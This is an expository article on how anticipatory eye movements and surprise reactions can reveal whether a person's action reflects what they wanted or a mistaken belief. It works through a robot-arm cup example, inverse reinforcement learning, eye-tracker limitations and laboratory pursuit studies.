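# Anticipatory gaze and surprise reactions as evidence of the outcomes a person expects

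## The signals and the problem they are meant to solve

Anticipatory gaze is the movement of a person's eyes to a place where something is about to happen. Surprise reactions, such as a change in pupil size, a frown or a muttered word, occur when the outcome is not the one the person expected. Psychologists use both signals to study what people predict, and robotics researchers use them to work out what a robot's operator is trying to do. Both also bear on the practical question of whether someone whose action led to a bad result wanted that result or was wrong about what the action would do.

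Aronson and Admoni's *Gaze for Error Detection During Human-Robot Shared Manipulation* describes a robot arm that its user steers with a joystick. The arm can move in more directions than the joystick's two axes can control at once, so the user presses a button to cycle through three modes. One mode slides the robot's hand horizontally, another raises, lowers and turns it, and the third tilts and rolls it. Suppose that cup A is on the table in front of the hand and cup B is on a shelf above it. The user pushes the stick forward, and the hand moves across the table to cup A.

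An observer who sees only the push and the movement can explain them in two ways. The user may have wanted cup A, and the controls worked as the user expected. Or the user may have wanted cup B, thought the arm was in the raising mode, and expected the push to lift the hand to the shelf. If the observer is a robot that learns from what people do and it wrongly settles on the first explanation, it will fetch cup A again next time.

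### Why the action leaves the question open

The user's push depends on how much they want each outcome, which researchers write as a number called the reward, and on their believed dynamics, meaning what they think will follow from each action, whether or not they are right. The observer sees only the push, and different combinations of the two can produce the same one. A user might push forward because they want cup A and understand the controls, or because they want cup B and misunderstand them. A stronger desire can also make up for less confidence. Someone who mildly wants a cup and is sure the push will reach it has about as much reason to push as someone who wants the cup twice as much but thinks the push has half the chance of reaching it.

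Observing more of a person's behaviour does not remove the difficulty. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from behaviour, and they explain the problem by counting. Suppose an observer knows exactly how often a person would take each possible action in each possible situation. With three situations and two actions, three numbers describe all of that behaviour. By Rawat and Rust's count, it takes 22 numbers to describe the rewards, the beliefs and the weight on the future behind it, so many different combinations of these would produce the same behaviour.

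The usual solution is to assume either the person's beliefs or their rewards and infer the other. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real odds, which, with some further restrictions, lets them infer the rewards. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis that starts from the rewards instead, since it seems safe to assume that a server wants only to win the game. Given that assumption and some limits on the form the beliefs can take, the directions in which players serve are evidence of what they believe about their chances. An experimenter can also set the goal by instruction. If the participant has agreed to fetch cup B, a push that ends at cup A was some kind of mistake. In a kitchen, nobody has given the person an instruction, and the robot has to find out what the person wants.

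*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example of what can happen when an observer assumes that a person's beliefs are correct. A robot stands on a grid, and a person who wants it to reach a treasure quickly chooses between two short stretches of movement. The person wrongly thinks that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, and therefore picks the stretch that goes left. A learning system that knows the grid does not wrap, and assumes the person knows this too, will conclude that the person values something on the left. Marklund and Van Roy also prove that, under certain assumptions, such comparisons can separate goals from beliefs if the system's model has a separate term for the reward the person expects after the stretch ends. But the proof starts from the person's preference between every pair of stretches,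 and joystick movements provide nothing close to that.

It is just as risky to assume that a user's mistakes come from false beliefs about the controls. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) start from the idea that actions that look clumsy may be close to the best ones available under the user's internal model of the controls. But they note that several internal models tend to fit the same actions equally well. An observer that has watched only one task can explain any action by saying that the user thought it led straight to the target. Their remedies are to watch the person do several tasks with known goals, and to favour internal models that stay close to the real controls. This should work for a lasting misunderstanding, and Reddy and colleagues assume that the internal model stays the same over time. A user who has forgotten for two seconds which mode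 the arm is in is a harder case, because the mistaken belief comes and goes, and evidence about it has to come from those same two seconds.

### Looks, corrections and reactions

People do more than push the stick, and what else they do falls roughly into three periods.

The user may look at a cup before the hand reaches anything. If their eyes jump to the shelf just as the stick moves forward, that is evidence for the mistake, while a jump to cup A is evidence against it. These are examples of natural gaze, which is where people look while doing a task. Some devices instead let users give commands by deliberately staring at a button or an object, and that kind of stare is an action like any other.

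The user can intervene while the hand is moving. Somebody who expected the hand to rise and sees it slide across the table will probably let go of the stick, pull it back or reach for the mode button. A correction is a change of action after the outcome begins to depart from what the person expected or wanted. A missing correction is also some evidence, since a user who lets the hand travel all the way to cup A probably does not mind where it is going. Both inferences can be wrong. People may correct the hand because they changed their minds or noticed halfway that the cup is dirty, and they may fail to correct it because they are too slow or too polite to intervene.

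Reactions come after the outcome is clear. They include changes in pupil size, electrical brain responses recorded from the scalp, facial expressions and speech. They come too late to keep the hand away from cup A, though they may still prevent the next error. Their advantage over early looks is that the observer knows what the person is reacting to. Unlike early looks, however, they can be triggered by the outcome itself, whatever the person expected, as when a cup smashes on the floor and makes people jump.

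Asking would often be simpler. "Did you mean the other cup?" takes two seconds, and the answer is much easier to interpret than a glance. Implicit signals are useful when asking is too burdensome. A person steering an arm makes a long string of small movements, and a robot that asked about each one would be too disruptive. Aronson and Admoni point out that people can move their eyes to take in something new much faster than they can move their hands. A camera can record these eye movements many times a second without interrupting the task, and some people who use assistive arms also find speech difficult. A question can also change the belief it is about, because a user who hears "are you sure?" will look at the mode light and realise the mistake. Still, when a question is easy to ask and answer and the stakes are high, a robot that guesses from glances is hard to justify.

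### Expecting, wanting and intending

A person expects an outcome if they think it likely, wants it if they prefer that it happen, and intends it if they have settled on bringing it about. The three usually occur together, so it is easy to treat a signal of one as a signal of another, even though any two of them can occur separately.

Expecting an outcome is easiest to distinguish from wanting it. A dental patient can expect pain without wanting it, and a person with a lottery ticket wants a prize they don't expect to win.

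Intending to do something involves a commitment that wanting to do it does not. Somebody can want a second slice of cake all evening and have no intention of eating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory that even a person's strongest desire is not an intention, because an intention controls what the person does, is not easily reconsidered and is a starting point for working out the means. People also intend to do things they would rather not do, such as visiting someone out of duty, but most philosophers hold that they still want to do them in the thin sense of being moved to act.

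A person can expect an outcome without intending it. In an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping for his pay. He foresees the deaths of the people inside but neither intends nor desires them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* draws a sharper contrast between two pilots who are equally certain that they will kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber kills them to break the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber aims at a military target and only foresees the deaths. Even a perfect measure of expectation could not distinguish the two pilots.

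Whether a person can intend something without expecting it is more contested. A user with a tremor may steer for the far cup while doubting that their hand will get there, and it seems natural to say that they intend to reach it. But the sentence "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd, and a number of philosophers conclude that intending to do something includes believing that one will succeed.

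These distinctions matter little in the joystick case. If the user made a mistake, they wanted cup B, intended to reach it and expected the hand to reach it, so a look at the shelf points to the mistake whichever of the three states drew their eyes there. The states coincide because the user chose the action freely and with some confidence. They no longer coincide when the arm moves by itself and a bystander stares at the glass it is about to knock over, or when a user pushes the stick only to find out what it does. A readout, which is an estimate of a mental state computed from a measured signal, therefore needs an argument about which state the signal follows, and that argument has to hold in the situation where the readout is used.

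### Eye movements and how a tracker records them

Only the fovea, a small region at the centre of the retina, sees fine detail, so people have to keep pointing it at whatever they need to see. They do this mostly by alternating between fixations, in which the eyes rest briefly on one place or object, and saccades, in which they jump to another. *Eye-Tracking Feature Extraction for Biometric Machine Learning* gives durations of 100 to 400 milliseconds for fixations and 10 to 100 milliseconds for saccades. A saccade that lands where something is about to happen is called a predictive saccade.

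In smooth pursuit, the eyes glide along with a moving object, ideally at its speed, and make small catch-up saccades when they fall behind. If they start to glide in the expected direction before the object moves, researchers call this anticipatory pursuit.

Most eye trackers today are video cameras with software. In a common design, a lamp shines infrared light on the eye, and the software finds the pupil and the lamp's reflection on the cornea in each image. These show how the eye has turned but not exactly where the person is looking, because the line of gaze does not match any visible feature of the eye and the difference varies from person to person. The tracker therefore has to be calibrated: the person looks at a handful of targets in known positions, and the software uses those images to work out how to convert later ones into gaze positions. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part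 3* (Nyström, Hooge and colleagues, 2025) gives about half a degree as the typical error of a good screen-based tracker after calibration. At a distance of one metre that is just under a centimetre, easily accurate enough to tell which of two cups a person is looking at.

The tracker records gaze position between 30 times a second on cheap devices and 2,000 on fast ones, and software then divides the recording into events. The rules for doing this are partly a matter of choice. *Hippocampal mechanisms underlying the resolution of competition in memory and perception*, for example, defined a saccade as any movement of at least 30 degrees per second and at least a quarter of a degree in size, and counted the stable periods in between as fixations. Smooth pursuit is hard to classify under such rules. *Soccer goalkeeper expertise identification based on eye movements* had to treat unusually spread-out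 fixations as pursuit because there was no generally applicable way to detect it. This could matter a good deal with a robot arm, since eyes following the moving hand may be recorded as one long fixation on no particular object.

An eye tracker's sampling rate matters when a study claims that a look came before an event. Thirty samples a second are enough to establish which cup a person fixated, but they leave up to 33 milliseconds of doubt about when the eyes began to move. Processing can also add a hidden delay. Nyström and colleagues mention a laboratory that eventually discovered a filter in its tracker was delaying the signal by 25 milliseconds.

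Calibration also drifts. If a head-mounted tracker slips or a person shifts in a chin rest, every later gaze position is off. Laboratories can often correct this. *No Evidence for Automatic Remapping of Stimulus Features or Location* corrected it by taking the eye position measured just before each trial, when participants were supposed to be looking at a known point, and shifting the data to match. When someone is reaching for a cup, there are few moments when they are known to be looking at a particular point. At a distance of one metre, an error of three degrees moves the recorded gaze about five centimetres, so a look at one cup could be recorded halfway to another cup ten centimetres away.

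Blinks leave gaps in the recording, since people blink about 20 times a minute for 150 to 400 milliseconds each time. Nyström and colleagues expect this alone to remove up to about a tenth of the data. The loss can be larger because the signal is also unreliable just before and after a blink. The hippocampal study discarded 200 milliseconds on either side of each blink. With that margin, twenty 300-millisecond blinks would remove 14 seconds of data from every minute.

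Head movement also complicates gaze tracking, because a person can look from one cup to the other by turning the eyes alone or the eyes and head together. A head-mounted tracker records the eyes relative to the head, along with a video of the scene in front, and a person or software must then work out which object the wearer was looking at in each frame. Trackers fixed below a screen avoid this step but stop working when people move out of range. A chin rest gives the cleanest data but prevents people from doing most kitchen tasks.

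Two of these errors are especially troublesome for studies of surprise. Talking or making a face can shift some head-mounted trackers by several degrees, and people do both when things go wrong. Many trackers also register a shift of gaze, sometimes of several degrees, when the pupil changes size but the eye has not turned. A researcher studying where people look after an unexpected outcome therefore has to rule out that the pupil's response to the outcome produced the apparent look.

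## How expectation signals enter a model of beliefs and wants

A look at cup B is evidence of a mistake only if mistaken users look there more often than users who understand the controls. To weigh such a look, an observer needs a model that gives the probability of each possible behavior, given the person's rewards and believed dynamics. Reddy and colleagues built such a model for hand movements, and it could naturally be extended to include looks and reactions.

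### From beliefs and rewards to a push

In the model, a person is in some state s, chooses an action a and ends up in a next state s′. For the cups, s is the position of the robot's hand, a is a push on the stick, and s′ is where the hand goes next. T(s′ | s, a) stands for the believed dynamics: the probability that the person gives to reaching s′ by doing a in s. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step, and γ is a number between zero and one that makes later rewards count for less. Together they determine Q(s, a), which measures how good the action looks to the person:

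Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over all the next states the person thinks possible. V is what the person still stands to gain from a state onwards, and it depends on the actions available there:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

The first formula, with V defined in this way, is the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation, a standard tool for planning, counts only the best action in each state. The soft version lets the other actions contribute too, because it describes somebody who usually picks good actions but not always the best one. The probability of each action grows with the exponential of its Q:

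P(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

An action whose Q is one unit higher is therefore about 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose, for example, that the cup the user prefers is worth 3, the other cup is worth 1, leaving the stick alone is worth 0, and the task ends when the hand reaches a cup. A user who wants cup B and is 90% sure that the push will lift the hand to it gives the push a Q of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1, or 2.8. So does a user who wants cup A and is 90% sure that the push will slide the hand to it. Both users push 94% of the time, so an observer can't tell from the push which of them is at the stick.

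### Inferring beliefs when the wants are known

Reddy and colleagues gave people tasks with known rewards and inferred T from their actions. Since T affects the actions only through Q, the algorithm fits both together. It maximizes the probability of the observed actions, with a penalty wherever Q and T violate the soft Bellman equation. Each task has its own Q because the rewards differ, but all tasks share one T because the person's idea of how the controls work is the same throughout.

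The researchers first tested this on simulated users whose beliefs they had chosen. One user steered a dot with arrow keys that changed its speed, but acted as if each key set the speed. The dot kept drifting, so it swung back and forth around the target or left the screen. The algorithm recovered the user's belief that the dot had no inertia, but it had 1,000 demonstrations of each of 49 tasks to learn from.

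The study with people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve people each made five attempts at each of nine tasks, which differed in where the flags stood. The researchers drew 100 random versions of the game's physics, varying engine power, game speed and five other settings, and looked for the versions under which the players' actions made the most sense. The best fit was a game that ran more slowly than the real one. Players seemed to underestimate gravity, and they often crashed.

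When a player pressed a button, the software used the fitted beliefs to work out where the player expected the craft to go. It then chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. With this help, players landed significantly more often (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed significantly less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). They made 84 actions a minute instead of 18. Their average rating of whether the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

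The fitted beliefs were useful, but it is less clear that the players held them. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower game is probably easier whatever the player believes. A player who understood the physics perfectly but could not press the buttons fast enough would also look like someone who believed the game was slower. Reddy and colleagues raise the related possibility that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too much thought. They also report that each player's own attempts produced the same fitted model as earlier players' attempts, which could reflect a shared misjudgement or just ordinary limits on dexterity. Recording the players' gaze might have helped distinguish these two explanations, because a player who expects a gentle descent should look at a different spot from one who sees the crash coming but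 is too slow to prevent it.

The method can fail badly if the observer has seen only one task. Reddy and colleagues warn that the fitted dynamics may then predict the best possible next state for that task, whatever the user does. The observer could then mistake what the user wants for what the user expects.

A second task helps because the same T has to explain the user's actions in both. If the user pushes forward when told to fetch cup B and again when told to fetch cup A, the belief that a push leads to cup B explains the first push but makes the second a poor choice. Reddy and colleagues' other remedy is to allow only beliefs in which each action has the effect of some real action, so the user can be wrong only about which button does what. In their simulations, this helped when the user mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, but gave uneven results when the mix-up differed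 from place to place. Forgetting the arm's mode is more like the second case, since the same push is right in one mode and wrong in another.

In a kitchen the observer does not know the rewards either. The algorithm can in principle run without knowing them, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the right dynamics too difficult to learn. In a simulated grid world, they also tried a variant of an older method that estimates rewards and dynamics together, which did better than chance but much worse than learning the dynamics first. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a general formula for inferring goals and beliefs together from actions. It scores each combination by how plausible it was beforehand and how probable it makes the actions. But the two users above push with exactly the same probability, so the formula could distinguish them only by prior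 plausibility. The observer needs evidence other than hand movements to distinguish them better.

### Adding looks and reactions

A simple model of looks gives each place x a pull on the eyes that depends on how likely the person thinks the hand is to go there and on how much the person wants what is there:

P(look at x) = exp[w T(x | s, a) + v R(x)] / Σ exp[w T(y | s, a) + v R(y)]

The sum runs over all the places y where the person might look. The weight w sets how strongly expectation affects where they look, and v sets how strongly reward does. If v is zero, looks reflect only what the person expects, and if w is zero, only what the person wants.

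This formula is illustrative, though published models contain parts of it. *Active inference and oculomotor pursuit* models how people's eyes follow a target that passes behind an obstacle, using adjustable parameters that represent beliefs about how targets move. In *A Resource-Rational Account of Human Eye Movements During Immersive Visual Search*, simulated searchers reproduced several features of how people search virtual scenes when they always looked at the object most likely to be the target. Both tasks set the goal in advance, so neither can show what happens when people want different things.

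*Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation* gives some reason to include both terms. Its participants steered through virtual mazes to goals that were visible only briefly. They divided their gaze between the reward's location and the parts of the maze that mattered for getting there, and the balance depended on how complex the maze was. If the same is true of robot arms, w and v will change with the task, so an observer cannot rely on values measured at a tidy table when the table is cluttered.

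The formula also assumes that the eyes and the hand follow the same believed dynamics. The title of a conference poster by Fiser, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), *Different effects of internal representations on decisions and eye movements*, gives a reason to doubt this. If the eyes and the hand can follow different beliefs, a look at the shelf may reflect an expectation that played no part in the push. A look can also come before a new decision. In *Primate Gaze Behavior Reflects Change of Mind in a Naturalistic Navigation Task*, Choi, Alefantis and colleagues (2026) showed humans and monkeys two goals in sequence and found that eye movements, which tracked the invisible target, predicted changes of decision. So a user who understands the controls and glances at cup B may be about to switch to it.

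Looking at something changes a person's beliefs as well as reflecting them. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) uses a person's position and gaze direction to work out which objects they can see, then updates its estimate of their beliefs. On that approach, a glance at the mode light just before the push would be evidence against a mistake about the arm's mode, because the user had just seen the light.

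Models of reactions need two more quantities. The surprise of an outcome o is minus the logarithm of the probability that the person gave it:

S(o) = −log T(o | s, a)

The reward prediction error is what the person got minus what they expected to get. Q already measures the second of these, so:

δ(o) = R(s, a, o) + γV(o) − Q(s, a)

In the cup example, the task ends at o, so the V term disappears. When the hand reaches cup A, the mistaken user, who gave this outcome a 10% chance, has a surprise of 3.3 bits and a reward prediction error of 1 − 2.8, or −1.8. The user who wanted cup A and gave that outcome a 90% chance has a surprise of 0.15 bits and a reward prediction error of +0.2.

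Surprise depends only on what the person believed, while the reward prediction error depends on what they wanted as well. A reaction may follow either or both:

P(reaction) = σ[c₀ + c₁S(o) − c₂δ(o)]

Here the function σ squeezes any number into the range from zero to one, c₀ sets how often the reaction occurs for no particular reason, and c₁ and c₂ set how much it depends on surprise and on bad news. A startled blink might have a large c₁ and a c₂ near zero, and a frown the opposite. This formula is also a construction. A reaction that depends on both surprise and bad news is ambiguous evidence, since a strong frown could mean that the outcome was unlikely and mildly bad or quite likely and very bad.

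*Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) contrasts the measure above, usually called Shannon surprise, with Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an observation changes a person's beliefs. A user who knows that the arm slips sideways on one push in twenty will find a slip improbable but learn almost nothing from it. If the user instead thought the arm was in the raising mode, the same sideways movement tells them they were wrong about the mode. If a reaction follows Shannon surprise, it will occur in both cases, and the observer may mistake a reaction to a random slip for a sign of a false belief.

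Recent systems that use gaze mostly infer either wants or beliefs. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, multiply the probability of the user's joystick movement under each goal by the probability of their gaze under that goal. Their model has no variable for what the user thinks the joystick will do, so a look at cup B can only count as a sign that the user wants it. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a system that predicts which of two texts people prefer, partly from estimates of how long readers would look at each word. The system models only preferences, and its gaze data come from another model rather than from readers' eyes.

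Falcone (2026), in *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator*, assumes that an operator's predictions cannot be observed directly. Falcone's simulated controller uses gaze and pupil size to infer how far the operator experiences the device as part of their own body, rather than to infer those predictions. *Inferring Beliefs and Control Parameters from Continuous Behavior* (2026) estimates hidden beliefs, but from continuous behaviour in general and without specifying what the person is trying to achieve. Joint inference of believed dynamics and rewards from gaze seems to be missing from the work of 2025 and 2026. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a task in which changing beliefs about coming events drove people's eye movements. It presents working backwards from natural behaviour as the way forward.

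A program can also learn to spot mistakes from labelled examples, without any model of wants. Eysenbach, Vondrick and Torralba (2016), in *Who is Mistaken?*, paid people to make eight-frame cartoon stories in which somebody believes something false, such as a woman who sits down after another character has pulled her chair away. Their program correctly judged whether a given character was mistaken 64.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they trained it on pictures with the characters facing the wrong way, accuracy fell to 52.5%, which suggests that it relied on which way characters were facing. It would struggle with a character who sits down on the floor on purpose, because it cannot represent what anyone wants.

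### How much a look or a frown is worth

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. In this example, an informed user wants cup A and knows where the push will take the hand. Suppose that each look lands on cup B with probability 0.5 if the user is mistaken and 0.2 if the user is informed (all numbers in the example are invented). One look at cup B then has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5, and three independent looks at it have a ratio of 2.5³, or about 15.6 to 1 in favour of a mistake.

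Suppose a camera monitoring the user's face reports surprise in 60% of cases where the user is surprised and 40% of cases where they are not. Each report of surprise has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Six in a row give a combined ratio of 11.4 to 1 and seven give 17.1 to 1, so it takes about seven trials to match the evidence from three looks.

That comparison makes both signals look stronger than they are, because it assumes that every observation points the same way. A mistaken user looks at cup B three times in a row only one time in eight, and the camera reports surprise on all seven trials about one time in 36. A trial without a report has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.6, which exactly cancels one report. When observations that point the other way are included, it would typically take about 12 looks or 34 camera trials with a mistaken user to reach odds of 15.6 to 1. A user rarely makes the same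 mistake 34 times before noticing, so a camera this weak is of little use for judging a single push.

The observer also has to consider how common mistakes are. If one push in twenty is a mode error, the odds of a mistake start at 1 to 19, and three looks at cup B raise them to about 0.8 to 1. The robot should put the chance of a mistake at 45%. At that level it has enough reason to slow down or ask, but not to head for the shelf.

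Observations are also rarely independent. A user who is already looking at cup B may keep looking there, or may look there because the cup is bright red. Suppose that half the time each look repeats the last one, whether the user is mistaken or informed, and that otherwise the user chooses afresh. After one look at cup B, the mistaken user looks there again with probability 0.75 and the informed user with probability 0.6. The second and third looks then have a ratio of 1.25 each, and the combined ratio for all three looks falls from 15.6 to 3.9. The camera's reports can also depend on one another, for example if it keeps classifying a habitual squint as surprise. With the same amount of repetition, seven reports in a row give a ratio of 3.3 instead of 17.1, and it would take 19 to pass 15.6.

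An observer who counts related observations as independent evidence can become very confident very quickly. A tracker that takes 30 samples a second records nine during a single fixation of 300 milliseconds. If the software counted each sample as a new look, one glance at cup B would give odds of about 3,800 to 1. Genua and colleagues assume that, once the goal is fixed, observations are independent of each other and gaze is independent of joystick input. They mix a fifth of the previous estimate into each new one, which damps sudden jumps but still lets repeated evidence build up. The assumed probabilities can also be wrong from the start. In Falcone's simulations, the controller failed when it treated an uninformative signal as informative, unless it had first been briefly calibrated with the operator.

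### A user who wants cup B but expects cup A

So far every user has expected to get the cup they wanted. A resigned user would like cup B but knows they can't reach it because the mode button is stuck, so they push the stick forward to get cup A, which is better than nothing. With the same rewards and the same 90% confidence, their Q for the push is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, and they push 77% of the time. The push itself is therefore only slight evidence against the user being resigned.

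| User | Wants | Expects | Chance that a look lands on B | Surprise when the hand reaches A | Reward prediction error | Value of A minus value of preferred cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | B | B | 0.5 | 3.3 bits | −1.8 | −2 |
| Informed | A | A | 0.2 | 0.15 bits | +0.2 | 0 |
| Resigned | B | A | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.15 bits | −0.2 | −2 |

How often the resigned user looks at cup B depends on what draws the eyes. If only expectation does, they look there as rarely as the informed user, and three independent looks at cup B still favour a mistake over resignation by 15.6 to 1. If only reward does, they look there as often as the mistaken user, and no number of looks can distinguish the two. An observer who considered only the mistaken and informed users, and thought them equally likely at first, would be 94% sure of a mistake after three independent looks at cup B. An observer who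 thought all three users equally likely at first, and knew that only reward drew the eyes, would put the probability of a mistake at 48%, resignation at 48% and the informed user at 3%. The looks would show quite reliably that the user wanted cup B, which may be enough for a robot to choose what to fetch, but they would not show whether the user had misunderstood the controls.

Reactions could distinguish the two. Both users are disappointed with cup A, but only the mistaken one is surprised, so disappointment without surprise suggests resignation. The reward prediction error mostly doesn't capture this everyday kind of disappointment, because the resigned user expected little and got about that much, which leaves an error of only −0.2. A model also has to include the value of the outcome itself, as in the last column of the table. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*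 (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) describes experiments that support including both the outcome's value and the prediction error. People's judgments of how a gambler would feel depended on how much the gambler had won and on how that compared with the expected winnings. But this is evidence about how people think emotions work, and real gamblers might feel differently.

A single report of displeasure without surprise would be weak evidence. If a second camera detected displeasure as poorly as the first detects surprise, that report would raise the probability of resignation from 48% to 59% and lower the probability of a mistake to 39%.

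Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, published a model that infers beliefs and desires jointly from reactions. It multiplies the probabilities of four things: the combination of belief and desire, the action given that combination, the person's reaction before the outcome, and their reaction after it. The model was meant to predict how human observers read others, and its inputs came from people's ratings rather than from measured faces. Its predictions had correlations of at least 0.95 with people's judgements.

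Their first experiment included close counterparts of the mistaken and resigned users. Participants read about Grace, who learns that a plane has crashed on a route her colleague John often flies. In different versions of the story, Grace wants John to live or to die, and thinks he was on that plane or on a safe one. Participants then learned whether John had survived and saw a photograph of Grace's face as she heard the news. When John had died and Grace had wanted him to live, participants could tell what she had wanted, but not whether she had thought him safe, like the mistaken user, or already dead, like the resigned one. The researchers had blended surprise into her face whenever the news contradicted her belief, but this did not help participants tell the two cases apart. Participants rated the right combination of belief and desire highest in only two of the story's eight versions.

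In the second experiment, participants also saw Grace's face before she knew the outcome, and they rated the right combination of belief and want highest in all eight cases. A change from happy to sad meant that she had wrongly expected the outcome she wanted, while a face that was sad both times meant that she had expected the bad one. Wu, Baker and colleagues report in *Children's ability to infer beliefs and desires from emotional reactions* that children with an average age of 5.9 could also use such changes, although they did not take a surprised face as a sign of a false belief. A robot might therefore learn more by comparing the user's face during the push with their face afterwards than by looking for surprise at the end. However, Grace's expressions were made to fit her mental states, and a person steering a robot arm may show no expression while the hand is moving.

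When Grace had caused the outcome herself, even two reactions were not always enough for participants to infer her belief. In later experiments, she put a white powder, which she took for either sugar or poison, into a colleague's coffee. Participants failed to infer her belief when her action made little sense given what she believed and wanted, as when she thought the powder was poison but wanted the colleague to live. The resigned user also knowingly brings about an outcome they would rather avoid. An observer who does not know that the mode button is stuck will find the user's push hard to explain, and may assume it was a mistake whatever the user's face shows.

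## Laboratory studies of predictive eye movements

In a laboratory, the experimenter can control exactly how a target moves and give everyone the same task, such as following the target or hitting it. If people who have seen different movements then look at different places before the next outcome, it is probably because they expect different outcomes. In terms of the two-weight model of looks, these experiments keep reward roughly constant and measure how strongly expectation draws the eyes.

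### Eyes that move before the target

Anticipatory pursuit starts before the target moves. Because the eyes take about a tenth of a second to respond to motion, researchers also count as anticipatory any drift in the expected direction during the first tenth of a second after the target starts moving.

The psychologist Eileen Kowler tested whether anticipatory drift of the eyes reflects what people expect or only what they have recently seen. In *Cognitive Expectations, Not Habits, Control Anticipatory Smooth Oculomotor Pursuit* (1989), she showed people a target that moved down a tube shaped like an upside-down Y and out through one of its two branches. When nothing indicated which branch the target would take, the eyes tended to drift towards the one it had taken on recent trials. When a barrier blocked one branch, or a voice named the correct one, the eyes drifted towards the branch the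 target was about to take, and recent trials mattered much less.

People still rely on what they have seen when they have no other information. Pasturel, Montagnini and Perrinet (2020), in *Humans adapt their anticipatory eye movements to the volatility of visual motion*, showed twelve people a small ring that moved left or right on each of 600 trials. The probability of a rightward movement changed abruptly, on average once every 40 trials, and stayed constant in between. On one day, participants moved a cursor before each trial to show how sure they were that the ring would go left or right. On another day, they watched the same sequence while a tracker recorded their eye movements, and none of them noticed the repetition.

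The researchers compared participants' eye velocity and ratings with a model that estimated the current odds from the trials so far, allowing for the chance that the odds had just changed. On average, the model's estimate accounted for 46% of the trial-to-trial variation in a person's eye velocity and 67% of the variation in their ratings. The true odds, which participants could not know, accounted for 38% and 49%. Eye velocity therefore matched what a person could reasonably have believed more closely than it matched the true odds, as a signal must if it is to be used to infer the dynamics a person believes in.

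But each person's eyes and ratings seemed to reflect somewhat different beliefs. When Pasturel and colleagues fitted the model to each participant, they matched the eye movements best by assuming that the odds changed about every 14 trials, and the ratings by assuming about every 36, so the eye movements depended more on the last few trials than the ratings did. People whose ratings adapted quickly did not tend to have eye movements that adapted quickly, although twelve participants are too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

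The drift also depends on how fast people expect the target to move. Carneiro Morita, Souto and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory smooth pursuit eye movements scale with the probability of visual motion*, used a target that always moved in the same direction but at one of two speeds. The only participants in the first experiment were three of the paper's authors, and the speeds were 5.5 and 16.5 degrees per second. Their eyes drifted an estimated 3.48 degrees per second faster when the target was always fast than when it was always slow (95% confidence interval 3.14 to 3.84). Between these extremes, the drift rose in proportion to the probability of a fast target. In a second experiment, with 13 people and speeds of 11 and 33 degrees per second, the estimated difference was 2.74 degrees per second (1.82 to 3.66). A single slow trial also lowered the drift on the next trial by roughly half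 a degree per second, though the size of this effect depended on the probability of a fast target.

Eight people then followed targets that sped up, slowed down or kept a constant speed. Each block contained only one kind of movement, so participants always knew what was coming. Their eyes drifted a little faster before targets that would speed up. The drift sped up by 0.24 degrees per second for each extra degree per second of starting speed, but by only 0.017 for each extra degree per second squared of acceleration. Participants differed a great deal.

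These results might mean that people had learned how the target accelerated, or they might have remembered only its average speed. To check, Carneiro Morita and colleagues compared an accelerating target with a decelerating one that had the same average speed over the half-second movement. The eyes drifted faster before the decelerating target, which started faster, so an average over the full half-second cannot explain the drift. An average over the first 150 to 190 milliseconds would explain the drift before accelerating targets, but for decelerating targets the same calculation gave periods that were close to zero or negative, which makes no sense. Participants could also have found by trial and error which drift kept their eyes closest to the target, without learning anything about how it moved. Rewarding particular eye movements can also change the drift.

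### Looking where a ball will bounce

Cricket batters have good reason to look ahead, because they may have less than 0.6 seconds to hit a ball that usually bounces before it reaches them. Land and McLeod (2000), in *From Eye Movements to Actions*, recorded the eye movements of three batters: a professional, a good amateur and a weaker amateur. The batters briefly followed the ball after its release, then made a saccade to the place where it would bounce. Better batters made this saccade earlier. With only one player at each level, that ranking could easily be due to chance, and Vater and Mann (2022), in *Are predictive saccades linked to the processing of peripheral information?*, report that a later study with more players did not find it.

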